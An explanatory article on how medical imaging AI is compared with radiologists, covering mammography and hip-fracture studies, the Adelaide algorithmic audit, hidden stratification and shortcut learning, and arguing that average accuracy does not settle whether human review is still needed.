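# Medical AI that outperforms specialists on one task, and why its failures still call for human review

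## What does it mean to say that a medical AI beats specialists?

Narrow medical AI is software built and tested for one clinical task, such as detecting hip fractures on X-rays or breast cancer on mammograms. Most of these systems interpret images. On some tasks, they now make fewer errors than the specialists who took the same test. A hip-fracture system from Adelaide outscored every radiologist in its comparison, and Google has reported a similar result for a mammography system.

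A result showing that a medical AI beats specialists is an average over one set of patients. A hospital deciding whether a doctor must still look at every image also needs to know which patients the software gets wrong, and whether a doctor would have got them right. Software can be more accurate than the doctor on average and still miss things the doctor would have caught. The average alone does not show how often that happens, so the hospital cannot use it alone to decide whether human review is still needed.

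### From labelled images to a decision

Developers start with a large collection of past images, each labeled as showing cancer or no cancer, or a fracture or no fracture. The software is a neural network, a long chain of calculations containing millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes the brightness of each pixel and produces a single score, often between 0 and 1. At first the scores are worthless. During training, a program compares each score with the label, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After many passes through the collection, images with cancer mostly get high scores and the rest mostly get low ones. The developers then freeze the weights and test the network on images not used in training.

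Earlier detection software relied on features that engineers specified by hand. Modern networks learn the features directly from the images, as *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) explains. No one gives the network a definition of a tumour, so it learns whatever pixel patterns correlated with the label.

Someone has to choose a threshold above which the AI's score counts as positive. In breast cancer screening, a lower threshold catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women. Radiologists make the same trade-off, even if they never set a numerical threshold. Their recall rate, the share of screened women they call back for further tests, ranges from 2–3% in northern Europe to as much as 12% in the United States, according to *Standalone AI for Breast Cancer Detection at Screening Digital Mammography* (Yoon, Strand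 and Baltzer, 2023). Much of that gap reflects differences in the recall rate each country considers acceptable, so a higher or lower rate doesn't necessarily mean a difference in skill.

### How researchers keep score

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Both change with the threshold for flagging a case, so researchers often also report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a system scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. A perfect system has an AUC of 1.0, and guessing gives 0.5. With an AUC of 0.84, the system would score a mammogram with cancer above one without cancer 84 times in 100.

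The AUC is convenient because it can be calculated without agreeing on a threshold, but Ciurescu and colleagues consider it a poor summary for screening. It averages over thresholds that no screening programme would use, and two systems with the same AUC can perform very differently at the threshold a programme would use.

All of these measures need a reference standard, the evidence that researchers take as the truth. For a woman with a suspicious mammogram, this is usually a biopsy. Nobody biopsies a woman whose mammogram looks normal, so researchers wait to see whether cancer appears. A cancer diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due is called an interval cancer. *Breast screening* (2024), the official English guidance on these cancers, reports that for every 1,000 women screened, about nine have a cancer found at screening and about three more have an interval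 cancer. In about 80% of the interval cases, reviewers find no visible cancer on the earlier mammogram. On these figures, a reader who never overlooked a visible cancer would still have a sensitivity of only about 80% if every interval cancer counts as a miss.

Many European programmes use double reading to reduce missed cancers, and England requires it. Under *Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (2024), two readers interpret every mammogram, and a third reader or a small panel can settle disagreements, a step called arbitration. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* reports that first readers in the Region of Southern Denmark had a sensitivity of 63.7% and a specificity of 97.8%, while double reading with arbitration reached 73.9% and 97.9%. Software could therefore beat the typical radiologist in that region and still do worse than the screening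 programme.

### Ten thousand women

Take 10,000 women who attend screening, 80 of whom have breast cancer. That is a realistic proportion: in 2024/25 the English programme found 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women screened, as reported in NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). Let an AI system have a sensitivity of 90% and a radiologist 80%, and give both a specificity of 95%. (The sensitivities are round numbers, and higher than the Danish ones.)

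| | AI | Radiologist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found | 72 | 64 |
| Cancers missed | 8 | 16 |
| False alarms among 9,920 healthy women | 496 | 496 |
| Women flagged in total | 568 | 560 |

The AI is plainly the better reader. It finds eight more cancers for the same number of false alarms. (Most flags are wrong in both columns. When only 80 women in 10,000 have the disease, even a 5% error rate among the healthy swamps the true cases.)

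Now suppose the radiologist, working independently, finds five of the eight cancers that the AI missed. Although the radiologist is worse than the AI on average, together they flag 77 of the 80 cancers, five more than the AI alone.

This second look can increase the number of false alarms, from 496 if both readers flag the same healthy women to 992 if they flag entirely different ones. Arbitration can dismiss many of these, but it may also dismiss a real cancer.

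Five out of eight is a modest assumption. If the two readers' misses were unrelated, a radiologist with 80% sensitivity would catch 6.4 of the eight on average. But the number could also be zero, if all 64 cancers that the radiologist finds are among the AI's 72. The table would look the same in either case, because sensitivity and specificity describe each reader separately and don't show how much their mistakes overlap.

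Researchers can measure the overlap when the AI and the radiologists read the same women's mammograms. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* did this with 249,402 screenings from the same Danish region, which included 2,033 cancers. In one analysis, the researchers set the AI's threshold so that its sensitivity matched that of the radiologists who read the mammograms first. The AI flagged 1,292 cancers and the radiologists flagged 1,291, but not all of them were the same cancers. Of the cancers found at screening, the radiologists flagged 1,252 and the AI flagged 1,166. Of the interval cancers, the radiologists flagged 39 and the AI flagged 126. So the radiologists flagged at least 86 cancers that the AI did not, and the AI flagged at least 87 that the radiologists did not.

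The AI's high scores on the interval cancer mammograms don't prove that it would have led to earlier diagnoses. Nobody acted on the scores at the time, and further tests might not have confirmed a cancer that early.

### What a claim of superiority rests on

Most claims that AI beats doctors come from reader studies, experiments in which doctors and an AI system interpret the same set of images. One of the best known drew on nine earlier sets of mammograms, with 2,652 examinations and 101 radiologists. The AI had an AUC of 0.840, against an average of 0.814 for the radiologists, and did better than 61.4% of them, according to a summary from Radboudumc (2019), a Dutch university hospital. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.003 to 0.055. The study showed non-inferiority, meaning that the AI was not worse than the average radiologist by more than a margin fixed in advance.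 It did not show that the AI was better, because the interval includes zero. The same result can be described as "outperformed 61% of radiologists" or "about as good as the average radiologist", and about four in ten of the radiologists did at least as well as the AI.

Whether an AI beats specialists depends heavily on which radiologists it is compared with, because their performance varies widely. OBG Management's *Do radiologists vary widely in how they interpret diagnostic mammograms?* (2008) summarised a study of 123 radiologists who had interpreted mammograms of women with signs or symptoms of breast cancer. Their sensitivity ranged from 27% to 100%, with a median of 79%. An AI system with a sensitivity of 85% would be far more sensitive than some of these radiologists but less sensitive than others.

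The result also depends on the setting. Yoon and colleagues pooled 16 studies covering 1.1 million examinations. In the six reader studies of ordinary digital mammography, the AI systems had a pooled AUC of 0.87 and the radiologists 0.81, a statistically significant difference. In seven studies that used the original readings from real screening programmes, the AI systems had 0.89 and the radiologists 0.96, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI systems' AUC barely differed between the two settings, while the radiologists' was much higher in practice. Ciurescu and colleagues also found little difference in the AI systems' AUC in a newer set of 14 studies: 0.891 on sets with extra cancer cases added and 0.889 on consecutive screening patients. In the studies that Yoon and colleagues pooled, specificity was about 82% for the radiologists and 77% for the AI systems in the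 reader studies, but 96% for both in the screening programmes.

Radiologists seem to do worse in experiments than at work. Gur and colleagues tested this in *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) by asking nine experienced radiologists to reinterpret mammograms they had already read in the clinic. Yoon and colleagues recount that the radiologists performed worse in the experiment and differed more from one another. Radiologists in an experiment know that no woman will be harmed by a miss or frightened by a needless recall, and may well behave differently. If so, part of the AI's lead in reader studies comes from the experimental setting.

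The evidence does not establish that radiologists are ahead. Comparisons with the original readings favour the radiologists, because their suspicions decided who had a biopsy. A cancer that they recalled was recorded as a cancer, but one that only the AI flagged counts in its favour only if it surfaced during follow-up. The non-significant difference across seven studies does not prove that the two are equal, either. Individual screening studies have mixed results. In one listed by Ciurescu and colleagues, the AI had an AUC of 0.83 and the radiologists 0.93. In a Korean study, *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* (2024), the AI matched the radiologists on sensitivity and beat them on specificity, recall rate and AUC.

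How common the disease is in the test set also affects the result. In two of the reader studies that Yoon and colleagues pooled, half of the examinations showed cancer, compared with 1% in the largest screening cohort. If 5,000 of the 10,000 women in the example above had cancer, about 95% of the same AI's flags would be correct instead of 13%. The people without the disease may be unusual as well. *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* (2026) covered 959 men who all later had a biopsy, and 86.5% of them had clinically significant cancer. The radiologists' specificity was 20.9% and the AI's was 37.2%. Those percentages are weak evidence of how either would do with ordinary patients, because they rest on only about 129 men without significant cancer, all of whom had worried a doctor enough to be sent for a biopsy.

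The result also depends on what the doctors were allowed to know. English screening readers should have a woman's earlier mammograms and any symptoms she reported, which helps them tell a new change from an old one. Many test sets leave this information out. In the prostate study by Saha, Bjartell and Huisman (2024), *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)*, the AI beat radiologists reading for the study, with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.86, according to *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics*. But it did not demonstrate non-inferiority to the readings that hospitals had made in routine multidisciplinary practice, according to The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI*. A smaller British study, *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* (2025), also used original readings by radiologists supported by a multidisciplinary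 team. The AI had an AUC of 0.91 and the radiologists 0.95, but the researchers still called the AI non-inferior because they had decided to accept a difference of up to 10%.

That British study also shows how hard it is to establish who has cancer. Most men with a negative scan had no biopsy, and the researchers assumed that they were free of cancer. If the original radiologists missed a cancer in one of those men, their reading would count as correct, and an AI system that flagged the cancer would be marked down for a false alarm. Longer follow-up reduces the problem, but only half of the studies that Yoon and colleagues pooled required a negative screen after at least two years. A test can also give credit for a cancer marked in the wrong place. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI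 system with 1,258 trained readers and scored the cancers in two ways, by breast and by the exact lesion marked. When scored by breast, a reader gets credit for flagging the correct one even after marking a harmless spot in it.

Even if a system passes on all these counts, against good radiologists with full histories and ordinary patients, the test has only compared software alone with doctors alone. A hospital that keeps a human reviewer uses the two together. The doctor might catch cases that the software missed, or might overlook them because the software had cleared them. Sánchez (2026) therefore argues in *Augmentation or erosion?* that a model's accuracy is not enough to establish a benefit, and that researchers should measure clinicians directly, with and without the system. The European Society of Breast Imaging keeps the radiologist in charge for now. In its recommendations, published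 in *ESR Essentials*, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) accept that AI seems to make mammography screening more accurate, but leave radiologists free to overrule it without giving a reason, because nobody has shown that patients do better in the long run. The case for human review depends on two numbers that a superiority test does not measure: how many of the software's misses a doctor would recognise unaided, and how many the doctor still recognises after seeing the software's answer.

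## How can a system that beat every radiologist tested miss an obvious fracture?

Researchers in Adelaide trained a neural network to find broken hips on X-rays and compared it with five radiologists. It had higher sensitivity and specificity than any of them. One of the researchers, a radiologist, then reviewed its errors one at a time and found that it had missed a fracture whose broken ends had moved so far apart that the hip looked wrong at a glance. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) published both results in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*. They knew of no earlier audit of a medical AI system.

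A hip fracture is a break near the top of the thigh bone. Up to one in ten patients with a suspected hip fracture get no diagnosis from the first X-ray and go on to further scans. Only about a third of those patients have a fracture. The team hoped that software could settle more cases from the first X-ray, which would reduce the number of scans and get people to surgery sooner. That aim shaped how they scored the doctors.

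### The comparison

The network learned from 45,786 images of single hips from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, 4,861 of which showed a fracture. The team left out hips containing metal from earlier surgery, so the system can't be used on those. For the test, they randomly selected 200 fractured and 200 unfractured hips from emergency patients whose images weren't used in training. The reference standard combined radiology reports, later scans and surgical records, with at least six months of follow-up.

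Three of the five radiologists specialised in bones and joints, and all had at least five years' experience as specialists. They worked on high-quality monitors, but knew only that each patient had come to an emergency department and needed a pelvic X-ray. In her doctoral thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, Oakden-Rayner (2022) accepts that radiologists don't normally work this way. The experiment tested how well they could see a fracture, which is only part of diagnosing a patient.

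The AI had an AUC of 0.994 and the five radiologists 0.969, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The radiologists gave yes-or-no answers instead of scores, so each produced only one pair of sensitivity and specificity values. The team fitted a curve through the five pairs and measured the area under it. Three more radiologists, working on ordinary hospital monitors, reached 0.943, and five doctors from other specialties reached 0.902.

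The team set the AI's threshold at 0.62, aiming to match the best radiologist's sensitivity. At that threshold, the AI had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 99.5%, while the best figures for any doctor were 94.5% and 97.5%. The AI missed nine fractures, compared with eleven for the most sensitive doctor, and raised one false alarm, compared with five for the most specific doctor. Both of the doctors' best figures fall within the AI's confidence intervals, which run from 91.8% to 97.9% for sensitivity and from 97.0% to 100% for specificity. The AI clearly beat the average of the five radiologists, but its small leads over the best of them could easily be due to chance.

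### When a request for another scan counts as a miss

The doctors could give four answers for each X-ray: definitely a fracture, likely a fracture, likely not a fracture, or no fracture. Both "likely" answers meant the patient needed further imaging. Only "definitely a fracture" counted as positive in the main analysis, so a radiologist who looked at a broken hip and answered "likely a fracture" scored the same as one who answered "no fracture". In a hospital, the "likely a fracture" answer would have led to a CT or MRI scan, which would probably have shown the break.

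The team did this because they wanted to know how many patients the AI could spare a second scan, and when a doctor asks for a second scan, the patient isn't spared one. But they also reran the analysis with each uncertain answer counted the way it leaned, so that "likely fracture" became a positive. The radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, with a confidence interval of 0.958 to 1.000, which includes the AI's 0.994.

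Oakden-Rayner and colleagues rightly point out that forcing a choice does not reflect clinical practice, but the main analysis doesn't reflect it very well either if the concern is missed fractures. The study is good evidence that the AI could settle more cases from one X-ray than the radiologists were willing to, but much weaker evidence that radiologists would miss more fractures.

On the hardest cases, the radiologists scored slightly higher than the AI. Their AUC was 0.982, against 0.964 for the AI, on the nine fractures that the team labelled subtle, with little or no visible step in the bone. Nine hips are too few to support a firm conclusion, and a newer system may do better on such cases. According to AuntMinnie's *AI model on par with experts in finding femoral-neck fractures*, OccuNet, a system from Wenzhou, did better than radiologists and emergency doctors on fractures where the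 first X-ray had shown no definite break and only CT or MRI confirmed one.

### Ten wrong answers

The AI was wrong on ten of the 400 hips (2.5%). When Oakden-Rayner reviewed the images, she noticed that several of the ten had unusual bones. The team then checked all 400 and found six such hips, some with severe deformities of the ball of the joint and others with Paget's disease, which leaves bone thickened and coarsely patterned. The AI got three of these six wrong, missing two fractures and raising its only false alarm of the test. It made seven errors on the other 394 hips (1.8%).

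One of those seven was the displaced fracture. The remaining six had no obvious feature in common.

None of this was visible in the subgroups that the team had defined beforehand. Here are the results by how far the broken ends had moved:

| Displacement | Fractures | AI's AUC | Radiologists' AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subtle | 9 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Mild | 61 | 0.998 | 0.969 |
| Moderate | 56 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
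| Severe | 74 | 1.000 | 0.946 |

An AUC of 1.000 for moderate and severe displacement looks impossible for a system that missed a badly displaced fracture. It isn't, because the AUC measures only ranking. Suppose the AI gave the missed hip a score of 0.4 and nearly every healthy hip a score below 0.1. The fracture would rank where it should, and the AUC would be close to perfect. But 0.4 is under the threshold of 0.62, so the system would still report no fracture. (A few wrongly ranked pairs would also vanish in rounding, since 74 fractures and 200 healthy hips make 14,800 pairs.)

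Oddly, the radiologists' lowest figure is also for severe displacement, and the paper does not explain why. A curve fitted to five readers may be unreliable on groups this small. The paper also does not give the five radiologists' answers for the hip that the AI missed. The claim that a human would have caught the fracture rests on Oakden-Rayner's judgement of the image. She is confident, and in *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2022) she calls it "the sort of image even a lay person would recognise as completely abnormal".

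### Errors no human would make

Radiologists make many errors, but of a familiar kind. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper that shares Oakden-Rayner as an author, attributes 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging to perception. The abnormality is faint, or the reader doesn't search the whole image, or finds one problem and stops looking for a second. Software processes the whole image, so it doesn't fail in the last two ways. But it has only the patterns it learned in training and no general idea of what a hip should look like, so it can miss an abnormality that is obvious to a person if the image contains none of those patterns.

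The AI may have been misled by its use of a pattern radiologists call Shenton's line. On a normal X-ray from the front, the inner edge of the neck of the thigh bone lines up with the underside of the pubic bone to form this smooth arc, and a break in it is a sign of fracture. The researchers made heat maps showing which parts of each image had most influenced the AI's score. The maps tended to light up along the inner edge of the neck, which is part of Shenton's line, but hardly ever along the outer edge, even where the bone there was visibly broken.

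In the fracture the system missed, the hip's outer edge was plainly broken, but the displaced pieces had settled so that Shenton's line still looked like an unbroken arc. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to use an intact arc as the sign of a healthy hip, and that the fragments happened to resemble one. A radiologist could see the same false arc but would still notice that the rest of the hip was out of place.

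Oakden-Rayner calls this explanation "speculative" in her thesis, and one case cannot confirm it. The missed image differed from the others in many ways, including the angle of the leg, the exposure and the shape of the fragments, and any of these could have lowered the score. The heat maps are weak support because they show where the network was sensitive but not what it computed there, and the methods used to make them have known failings. In this study, the maps also did not highlight the outer edge in fractures that the AI got right. Testing the idea would require comparing the scores of badly displaced fractures with and without a false arc, or editing the arc in the missed image to see whether the score rose.

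### How the audit works

Liu and colleagues distinguish a single error from a failure mode, which is a tendency to malfunction whenever certain conditions are present. An algorithmic audit is a structured search for failure modes and for the harm each could do. (The authors also count a right answer reached for a bad reason as an error, because it makes wrong answers likely later.) They adapted the method from a framework that Raji and colleagues had proposed for AI in general. It has five steps:

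1. Scoping. The auditors write down what the system is for and what good it should do. The hip system detects fractures so that patients reach an orthopaedic ward sooner and have fewer needless scans. The auditors also name any outcome so bad that it must never happen.
2. Mapping. They follow the image and the patient through the hospital, before and after the software does its part. At each point they list what could go wrong, how bad it would be and how often it might happen. Engineers call this failure mode and effects analysis, and use it to anticipate how a device could fail.
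3. Collecting evidence. They gather test images, earlier evaluations and a description of the training data. A hospital can rarely inspect the code, but it gets most of the benefit by running its own images through the software.
4. Testing. They review every known error, looking for common features and for surprises. They compare results across groups of patients, including any new group that the error review suggests. Sometimes they also alter images on purpose to see what changes the output.
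5. Acting on the results. The developer can retrain the system on more of the difficult cases, narrow its intended use or move the threshold. (This system would have needed a new threshold at Stanford, where its sensitivity fell to 75%.) A hospital can't change the software, but it can add human checks, keep some patients away from it or stop using it.

For the hip system, the audit recommended watching for false alarms in patients with deformed hips and, if the problem proved real, excluding those patients from its intended use. Excluding them only works if someone knows a hip is deformed before the software gives its answer. The radiographer taking the X-ray might notice, or the patient's records might mention it. Otherwise a person has to look at the image first, which is the work the software was supposed to save. Liu and colleagues also worry that excluding groups of patients could leave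 those patients with worse care than everyone else.

### One row of a failure table

The mapping step produces a table with a row for every foreseeable failure. The illustrative row below is laid out vertically and uses the two scales from the hip audit. Both run from 1 to 4, with 4 the worst.

| Heading | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Failure | The system reports no fracture in a hip with a badly displaced one |
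| Possible cause | The fragments imitate an intact Shenton's line |
| Consequence | Surgery comes late, or the patient goes home with a broken hip |
| Severity | 4: could cause injury or death |
| Occurrence | 2: somewhat more than once in six months |
| Priority | 4 × 2 = 8, out of a possible 16 |
| Action | A doctor looks at every X-ray that the system clears; auditors collect similar fractures and test them |

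The severity score is easy to assign, but the occurrence score takes some guesswork. The Royal Adelaide images include about 5,500 that show a fracture, collected over 11 years, or roughly 500 a year. The AI missed one badly displaced fracture among 200 fractures, and at that rate it would miss two or three like it a year. On the audit's scale, a 1 means no more than once in six months, so this rate is just high enough for a 2. But an estimate based on one miss is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around one in 200 runs from about one in 8,000 to one in 36, which at this hospital means anything from one miss in 16 years to slightly more than one a month.

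Liu and colleagues therefore use the priority number to rank risks, so auditors look into a risk scored 8 before one scored 3. They warn against reading the number as a measure of safety or setting a cut-off for what is acceptable.

Many such tables also score detection, meaning how likely someone is to notice the failure before it does harm. The hip audit omitted this score because most of the failures would have been hard to notice in the existing workflow and so would have scored much the same. For the question of human review, though, detection is the most interesting score, because it depends on whether a doctor checks the image. A displaced fracture is about the easiest thing on an X-ray for a doctor to spot. Missing one is nearly harmless if a doctor reads every image independently, but if the software's negative result is enough to send the patient home, only the patient's pain might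 reveal the error. The error could therefore rank anywhere from near the bottom of the table to the top, depending on how a hospital uses the software.

### Can six hips prove anything?

The most striking number in the audit, the 50% error rate, comes from only six hips. Three errors in six gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 88%, so the true rate could be five times the system's average or more than thirty times.

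The concentration of errors in one small group could still be a coincidence, because Oakden-Rayner defined the group after seeing the errors and noticing unusual bones. Any ten images have something in common if one looks long enough. If the ten errors had fallen at random among the 400 hips, a group of six picked in advance would contain three or more of them only about once in 4,600 tries. Because these six were picked afterward, that calculation makes the finding seem firmer than it is.

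The researchers' better reply is that an audit is meant to find hazards, not to estimate rates. They grant that this audit's findings may not be statistically reliable, and the companion paper adds that any pattern found this way needs to be confirmed in a larger sample.

In a search for hazards, six hips are enough to justify a closer look, and perhaps a temporary human check on patients with abnormal bones, but they can't support a claim that the system fails on half of all abnormal hips. If the suspicion about abnormal bones is wrong, checking it wastes some hours of labelling X-rays. If it is right and nobody follows it up, patients with Paget's disease get a system that may be little better than chance for them.

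The team could have tested this suspicion on more of the AI's errors. The 400 hips came from a larger set of 4,577, on which the AI had a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 99.1%. That is about 70 errors, seven times as many as the audit reviewed, but the team labelled abnormal bones only among the 400.

An audit that finds no failures is weak evidence that the AI has none. If the AI fails on a type of hip that one patient in 1,000 has, a random sample of 400 patients has a two-in-three chance of including no one with that type.

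### Since 2022

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues wrote that they intended to test the system next in a randomised trial. As of December 2026, no registration or result for such a trial appears to be public.

Another system has reached a randomised trial. Oxford University Hospitals' *UK’s first randomised controlled trial of AI-assisted fracture detection in ED launched* (2025) describes a trial of RBfracture, a commercial product from the Danish company Radiobotics, in four NHS trusts. The protocol by Novak, Vaz and colleagues, *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, is for a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole groups of patients to one arm or the other. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Medical utility of artificial intelligence for fracture detection in the emergency department*, lists Radiobotics as a funder and gives planned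 dates of December 2025 to December 2026. The trial should show whether emergency departments do better with the software than without it. It does not test the Adelaide system, and even a large trial can miss a failure that affects only a few patients.

Audits have moved from research papers into professional guidance. The Australian and New Zealand college of radiologists was adding them to its practice standards soon after the study came out, according to the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems*. In Britain, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging*, guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, sets out checks for hospitals that already use such software. One of its case studies covers an audit of a system for detecting collapsed lungs, and another covers a misdiagnosis in children, for whom the software was not intended.

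Reviewing errors by hand is slow, and some researchers want to automate part of it. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) builds on slice discovery, in which a program searches for groups of images that a classifier tends to get wrong. It combines more than one type of data, because methods limited to one type, or to the categories already in patients' records, often overlook systematic failures. A tool like this might have pointed to the six abnormal hips, but it could not have found a pattern in the displaced fracture because there was only one.

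Most hospitals are poorly equipped to audit their AI. A survey cited in AuntMinnieEurope's *EU AI Act brings radiology AI oversight into daily practice* found that 48% of European radiology departments were using AI in clinical work by 2024. The same article reports that departments have no standard definition of an audit, and that few outside academic centres have the statistical expertise to run one. Departments also lack databases that link the AI's output to what later happened to the patient, so they can't list the errors an auditor would review.

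## What kinds of failure does a good average score hide?

The labels on the Adelaide hip X-rays recorded fractures but not deformed bones, so nobody found the errors on abnormal hips until a radiologist reviewed the cases by eye. Many medical datasets have the same weakness. A label such as "fracture" or "lung cancer" covers several conditions that look different on an image and carry different risks. Software can score well on the label overall but badly on one of those conditions. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) called this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, and found performance gaps of up to about 20% on clinically important subtypes.

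### How a subtype disappears into the average

Overall sensitivity is the average of the sensitivities for each subtype, weighted by how common each subtype is. If the subtypes make up shares p₁, p₂ and so on of all diseased cases, and the software detects them with sensitivities s₁, s₂ and so on, then:

overall sensitivity = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

If 20 of 1,000 fractures are of a rare type, software that finds all of the other 980 but only half of the rare ones has a sensitivity of 99%. Missing every rare fracture would lower its sensitivity only to 98%. In the Adelaide reader study, the 95% confidence interval for the AI's sensitivity was about six percentage points wide, so the overall figure would not reveal a drop that small.

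The average can rise even when detection of the rare type gets worse. Suppose an update raises sensitivity on the common fractures from 95% to 97% but cuts it on the rare ones from 90% to 40%. Overall sensitivity rises from 94.9% to 95.9%.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a milder case in a network trained on hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. Its sensitivity was 98.1% on all 643 fractures, but only 91.1% on the 81 cervical fractures, which cross the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% on the 38 subtle ones. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but, on these figures, about seven of the twelve misses.

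The rare type often matters most, because serious diseases tend to be less common than mild ones. Radiologists therefore spend much of their training learning to recognise rare and dangerous variants. A network gets no such training unless someone labels the variants or gives errors on them extra weight.

### Collapsed lungs that a doctor had already treated

The best-known example involves pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. It can be fatal if untreated. The usual treatment for a large one is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray.

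Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist looked through its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. He then labelled the drains in the test set, and the researchers scored the two groups separately:

| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUC | Sensitivity when specificity is 50% |
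| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.87 | 94% |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 99% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 85% |

About 80% of the test images that showed a collapsed lung also showed a drain, which meant a doctor had already found and treated the condition. A hospital would want the software for the remaining patients, and on those the AUC was 0.77. A buyer could not have learned this from the overall AUC of 0.87.

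The drain may not explain the whole gap. Untreated collapsed lungs are often small, and the researchers note that radiologists commonly miss them too, so some of the images without a drain were probably harder to read. We therefore can't assume that a doctor's review will catch what the software misses, since both may struggle with the same faint line at the edge of the lung.

### Four conditions behind the failures

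The 2020 paper links poor performance on a subtype to four conditions, which can occur together:

- The subtype is rare, like the cervical hip fractures. Training reduces the total error, and a few images contribute little to it.
- The labels are poor. In a set of limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", the original labels marked just 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease as abnormal, perhaps because radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports.
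- The visible signs are subtle, as in a fracture with almost no step in the bone.
- A misleading cue goes along with the label, as the drain does with collapsed lungs.

The limb X-rays also show that rarity alone doesn't settle the matter. Degenerative disease was the most common of the subtypes examined, and the network did worst on it, with an AUC of 0.76. Metal implants were much rarer, but they are bright and sharp-edged on an X-ray, and the AUC for them was 0.98. (The researchers doubt that this particular gap would hurt anyone, because degenerative disease is seldom urgent.)

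These comparisons can't separate the causes, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment on everyday photographs. When they removed three-quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training data, accuracy on dolphins fell from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell only from 69% to 65%. When they gave a quarter of the mountain pictures wrong labels, accuracy fell by 17 points on mountains and by five points on the broader category.

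### Missed subtypes, shortcuts and unequal error

The cases that software gets wrong may share a form of the disease, lack a cue that the software relied on, or come from the same group of patients. These kinds of failure are easy to confuse, and each needs a different remedy.

The simplest failure a good average score can hide is a subtype that the model often misses. In mammography, one difficult sign is architectural distortion, where breast tissue looks pulled out of place without an obvious lump. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, published in 2025, reports that networks classifying small patches of mammograms missed abnormalities with this sign more often, even after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age. Training on more examples of the sign, with better labels, might help.

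A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Scanner quirks, hospital routines and imbalances between patient groups can all create shortcuts, according to *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026). In an extreme case during the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups built networks that seemed to detect the infection on chest X-rays almost perfectly. Their positive images came from one source and their negative images from another, so the networks could classify the images by any difference between the sources rather than by signs of the disease.

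In their 2021 paper *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a system for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays. Their positive images came from an online collection that included figures cropped from scientific papers, and their negatives came from the NIH collection. The network had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources but only 0.76 on images from Spanish hospitals, losing about half its advantage over guessing. Simpler networks showed the same drop.

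To find the cues, the researchers first mapped the pixels that most influenced the network. The maps often highlighted the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left and right. The style of these letters differed between the sources. Such maps are weak evidence by themselves, so the researchers also edited the images. When they replaced the letter in one positive image with one from a negative image, the network's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The network still classified the image as positive, so the letter wasn't its only evidence. Moving a patient's shoulders towards the top corners of the image raised the odds. The network had probably learned something about the disease as well, because a second type of network, trained to turn negative images into positive ones, altered the lungs as well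 as the letters.

Testing at another hospital doesn't reliably expose a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues give the example of a network that can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, that cue will help the network at both, and the test will look like a success.

The third kind is unequal error, in which software performs differently for patients of different ages, sexes or races. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a network to recognise an enlarged heart and tested it on 22,281 chest X-rays. Here are some of their results, all at one threshold:

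| Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 47% | 94% | 0.86 |
| White | 43% | 94% | 0.85 |
| Black | 60% | 89% | 0.86 |
| Aged up to 60 | 51% | 95% | 0.88 |
| Over 60 | 45% | 92% | 0.83 |

This research model has low sensitivity and does not outperform specialists, but its two gaps illustrate different problems. The network caught a larger share of enlarged hearts among Black patients than among white patients, and also raised more false alarms. It ranked the two groups' images about equally well, so the difference comes mainly from where the scores fall relative to the threshold, and a different threshold could remove much of it. For patients over 60, the ranking itself was worse, so moving the threshold would only exchange missed cases for false alarms.

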